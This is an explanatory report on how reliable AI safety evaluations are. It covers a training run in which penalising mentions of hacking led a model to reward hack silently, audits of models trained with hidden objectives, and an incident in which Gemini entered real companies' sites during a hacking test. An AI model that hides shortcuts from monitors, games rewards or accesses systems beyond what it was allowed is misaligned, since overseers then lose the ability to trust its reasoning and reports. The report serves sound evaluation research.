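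### When training uses the instrument

Written reasoning has been one of the most useful tools for testing models, because a model often describes a shortcut before taking it. A case that Google published in October 2026 shows how training can make this reasoning less reliable as evidence. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In this training run, the penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

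Google later analysed the run, and Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

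An evaluator who counted only words would have reported a large improvement. To see what probably happened, suppose the model initially took 100 shortcuts in a given number of attempts, 11 silently and 89 openly. If the total rose by 26% over the same number of attempts, there would be 126 at the end, 46 silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only about 10%. Use of the terminology fell much more, by 61%, perhaps because the model also used fewer such words when it still mentioned the shortcut. These counts are rough, because the features of a solution are only indirect signs of hacking.

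The model could avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. If it takes shortcuts without writing about them, it also keeps whatever reward they earn. Suppose an honest attempt earns an average of 0.5 points, a shortcut earns 1, and writing about a shortcut loses 2. The shortcut then scores −1 if the model writes about it and 1 if it doesn't, so training favours taking the shortcut silently over making an honest attempt.

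Google also examined a comparable run in which the process that assigned the penalty had no access to the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed about the same throughout that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the first one. The first run was small and not part of any product, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

The same argument applies to the other instruments. If a developer penalised a model whenever its activations suggested deception, training could remove the deception or merely the signal that the tool detects. Selecting between models creates a weaker form of the problem, even without a penalty. A developer that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best audit score will favour versions that behave well, but also versions whose faults the audit misses. A developer that kept one instrument out of both training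 and selection could use it to check the others.

Even without such training, written reasoning is more reliable for some models than for others. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what appears in its reasoning better than any current model can. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for this ability did not exist yet. An evaluator who trusted its reasoning as much as another model's would have been making an untested assumption.

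### Models with a planted fault

The best evidence for MRI came from a beating phantom whose ejection fraction investigators could calculate. The nearest equivalent for behaviour is a model that researchers have trained to have a hidden fault, sometimes called a model organism. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can check whether an audit finds it. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) includes such trials in its evidence on whether deception could have distorted the company's assessment of a model's goals.

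*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind test of whether investigators could find a model's hidden aim. Developers often train models using a reward model, a program that scores answers. The researchers taught a model about supposed flaws in reward models and trained it to exploit some of them. It then also exploited flaws that its training had never rewarded, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three found the hidden aim, using methods that included interpreting activations and searching the training data. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it.

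That result suggests that conversation alone is a weak test, but only four teams took part. Three successes out of four are compatible with any true success rate from about 19% to 99%.

*AuditBench* (2026) used 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that the model did not reveal when asked. An automated auditor investigated them with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that needed only the model's outputs, although tools for reading activations sometimes helped. Some tools that worked well on their own did not make the auditor more successful. The auditor found behaviours more easily when researchers had planted them using invented documents rather than example conversations.

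The two studies give different impressions of how much access to a model's internal workings helps. They don't really contradict each other, because they used different models and auditors, but the ranking of instruments evidently depends on the fault and on how researchers planted it. The beating phantom had a similar limitation because it imitated a normal heart.

A fault that arises naturally may be very different from a planted one. Researchers usually plant a fault by giving a finished model extra training on one theme, which may leave traces that make the fault easier to find. A natural fault may develop gradually during the main training, appear only in unusual circumstances and have no single theme. A successful audit of planted faults therefore shows only that an instrument can find some hidden behaviour. Failure is more informative, because an audit that misses a fault its designers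 know about will probably miss others too.

Researchers also can't calculate the true rate of a planted behaviour. They know which behaviour they tried to plant, but they have to test the model to learn how often it occurs, and those tests may have the same weaknesses as the audit.

Trials should include models without a planted fault, so that an auditor can't succeed by finding something wrong with every model. Suppose an audit detects eight of ten planted faults but also flags three of ten ordinary models. If one real model in ten has a serious hidden fault, then in every 100 models the audit will flag 8 of the 10 faulty ones and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so only 23% of the models it flags will be faulty.

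### Incidents as evidence

Incidents with real consequences could provide a fair way to judge between tests of behaviour, because they show what a model did outside the conditions that an evaluator designed. Such incidents changed a developer's judgement in September 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

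A Google case from May shows why such evidence can be hard to interpret. While a testing firm called Irregular was evaluating Gemini's hacking ability, the model got into the websites of three real companies. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) summarises the account Google gave The Verge and the Wall Street Journal. The model found public information online and guessed login details for sites it took to be part of the test, then stopped each time. Google called this "mistaken identity" and said the model had acted appropriately.

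The event is hard to classify as either test or deployment because it happened during a test but involved real companies. If Google is right about what the model believed, awareness of the test made its behaviour worse, since it got into sites that it might have left alone had it known who owned them. An evaluator who assumed that awareness always makes a model look safer would have corrected the result in the wrong direction.

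Access logs can show that the model entered a site and left, but not why. Google's explanation depends on what the model believed, and the evidence for that probably comes from the model's written reasoning. If so, the reference used to judge the instruments relies partly on one of them.

Google did not disclose the incidents until the Wall Street Journal approached it, because it did not consider them examples of misalignment. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticises the company for keeping quiet for months. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Google had been one of the few AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse. Someone comparing developers' public records before September would therefore have found none of these incidents in Google's.

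Published records can rank developers in the wrong order. If one developer publishes all ten of its incidents and another publishes only five of its 30, the second will look safer despite having had three times as many. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly will also find more incidents than one that doesn't. Rules that define a reportable event by what happened, such as any entry into an outside system without permission, would reduce selective reporting, because a developer could not leave out an event by deciding that the model meant no harm.

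Incident counts are also hard to interpret without the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. Three break-ins in 100 tests would be far more alarming than three in a million. Tests built from real usage provide that total, but they are poor at catching very rare events. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including such a failure, while a service that handles 100 million would have about ten on average. For events this rare, the only direct evidence may be records from real use, which become available only after the harm has occurred.

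Developers can also search ordinary use for misbehaviour that nobody has reported. OpenAI has AI judges look through past conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, then check whether the model had done something wrong. Conversations where the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain misbehaviour by OpenAI's standards. This method will tend to miss successful deception, because a user who never discovers a lie has no reason to be upset by it.
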